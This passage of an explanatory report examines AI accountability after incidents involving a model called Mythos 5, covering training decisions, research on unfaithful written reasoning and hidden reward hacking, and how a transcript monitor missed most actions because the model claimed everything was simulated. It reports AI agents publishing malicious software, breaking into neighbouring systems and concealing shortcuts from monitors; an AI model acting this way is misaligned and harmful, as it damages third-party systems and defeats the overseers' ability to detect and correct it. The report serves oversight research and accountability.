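None of this explains why Mythos 5 behaved worse than other Claude models, so Anthropic also looked at how it had trained them. It found no single cause, but it found a decision it regrets.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained partly on early versions of impossible tasks, which rewarded the model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. Anthropic was unsure about the quality of these tasks and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It released the version trained without them, which employees found much more usable. That version did slightly worse in the alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs.

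To test whether such tasks matter, researchers resumed training from a copy of the model saved midway through, using a wider range of them. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The median score was 6 for the saved copy, 4 for the released Mythos 5 and 2 for the new version. Anthropic now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake.

For accountability, this is more useful than anything in the incident transcript because it leads back to a choice people made, the evidence they had and the reason they gave. Kroll says traceability should establish facts of this kind. The choice could be traced only because Anthropic had kept the intermediate copy of the model and some account of the decision, neither of which would appear in a log of what the agent did.

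### Whether written reasoning is a reliable explanation

Researchers had already found similar problems in models other than Mythos 5, in simpler settings. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, and an honest explanation would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

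The team also trained models on questions where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. An auditor reading their reasoning would have found arguments for the wrong answers but hardly any mention of the hints that led to them.

Training can also make the reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide those plans and kept cheating.

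*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a similar problem, which arose when Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning during a training run. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

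If a bank disciplined staff for every awkward entry in its audit trail, it would soon have fewer such entries, even if staff behaved no differently. Google's mistake shows that a developer can produce the same effect in a model's transcripts without intending to. Someone reading the transcripts later could not tell that this had happened unless the developer disclosed how it had trained the model.

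Misleading reasoning in a transcript can cause errors in automated review as well as human review. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reviews transcripts after the event would have caught its incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

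Monitors should not ignore the reasoning, however. The same monitor would have caught the internal research model's break-in, but probably only because that model's reasoning identified the harm. The obvious solution is to check every transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and have a person review any run that either check flags.

Written reasoning is also better evidence of some things than of others. A model can use a hint in a multiple-choice question silently because the hint takes no working out, but an agent carrying out a long plan probably has to write much of it down. Around action 65, Mythos 5 wrote that it would publish the malicious software, but it didn't manage to do so until around action 1,400. Someone reading along would have had more than 1,300 actions to stop it. The reasoning accurately showed what the model was going to do, though it was a poor guide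 to why the model treated this as acceptable.

### What outsiders can confirm

A transcript records both an agent's actions and its stated reasons. The actions also leave traces on computers that the laboratory doesn't control.

| Part of the transcript | Who else might hold evidence of it |
|---|---|
| The form sent to the police | The Philadelphia police, whose system stored the tip |
| The software that Mythos 5 published | The public repository and the operators of the 15 systems that installed it |
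| The break-ins | The organisations affected, if they kept their own logs |
| The model's written reasoning | Nobody outside the test |

Mistakes about what an agent did are therefore fairly easy to correct. The day after publishing its September assessment, Anthropic corrected two details. The repository had removed the malicious software in less than an hour rather than about 90 minutes, and the internal research model had broken into one neighbouring system rather than several. The repository and the owners of the neighbouring systems could check these details against their own logs.

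Correcting the claim that Claude believed it was in a simulation took six weeks of experiments, and the result is still open to interpretation. Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Tamper-evident storage such as Agent Flight Recorder could prove that nobody had edited the reasoning, but not that the reasoning accurately described why the model acted.

Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can now read what the model wrote and did. Testing the model's reasons also requires rerunning the same model with the evidence changed. If the Commission opens its investigations, it could confirm much of what the agents did by asking the affected organisations for their logs. To find out why they did it, the Commission would need access to the models, including unreleased ones such as Anthropic's internal research model.
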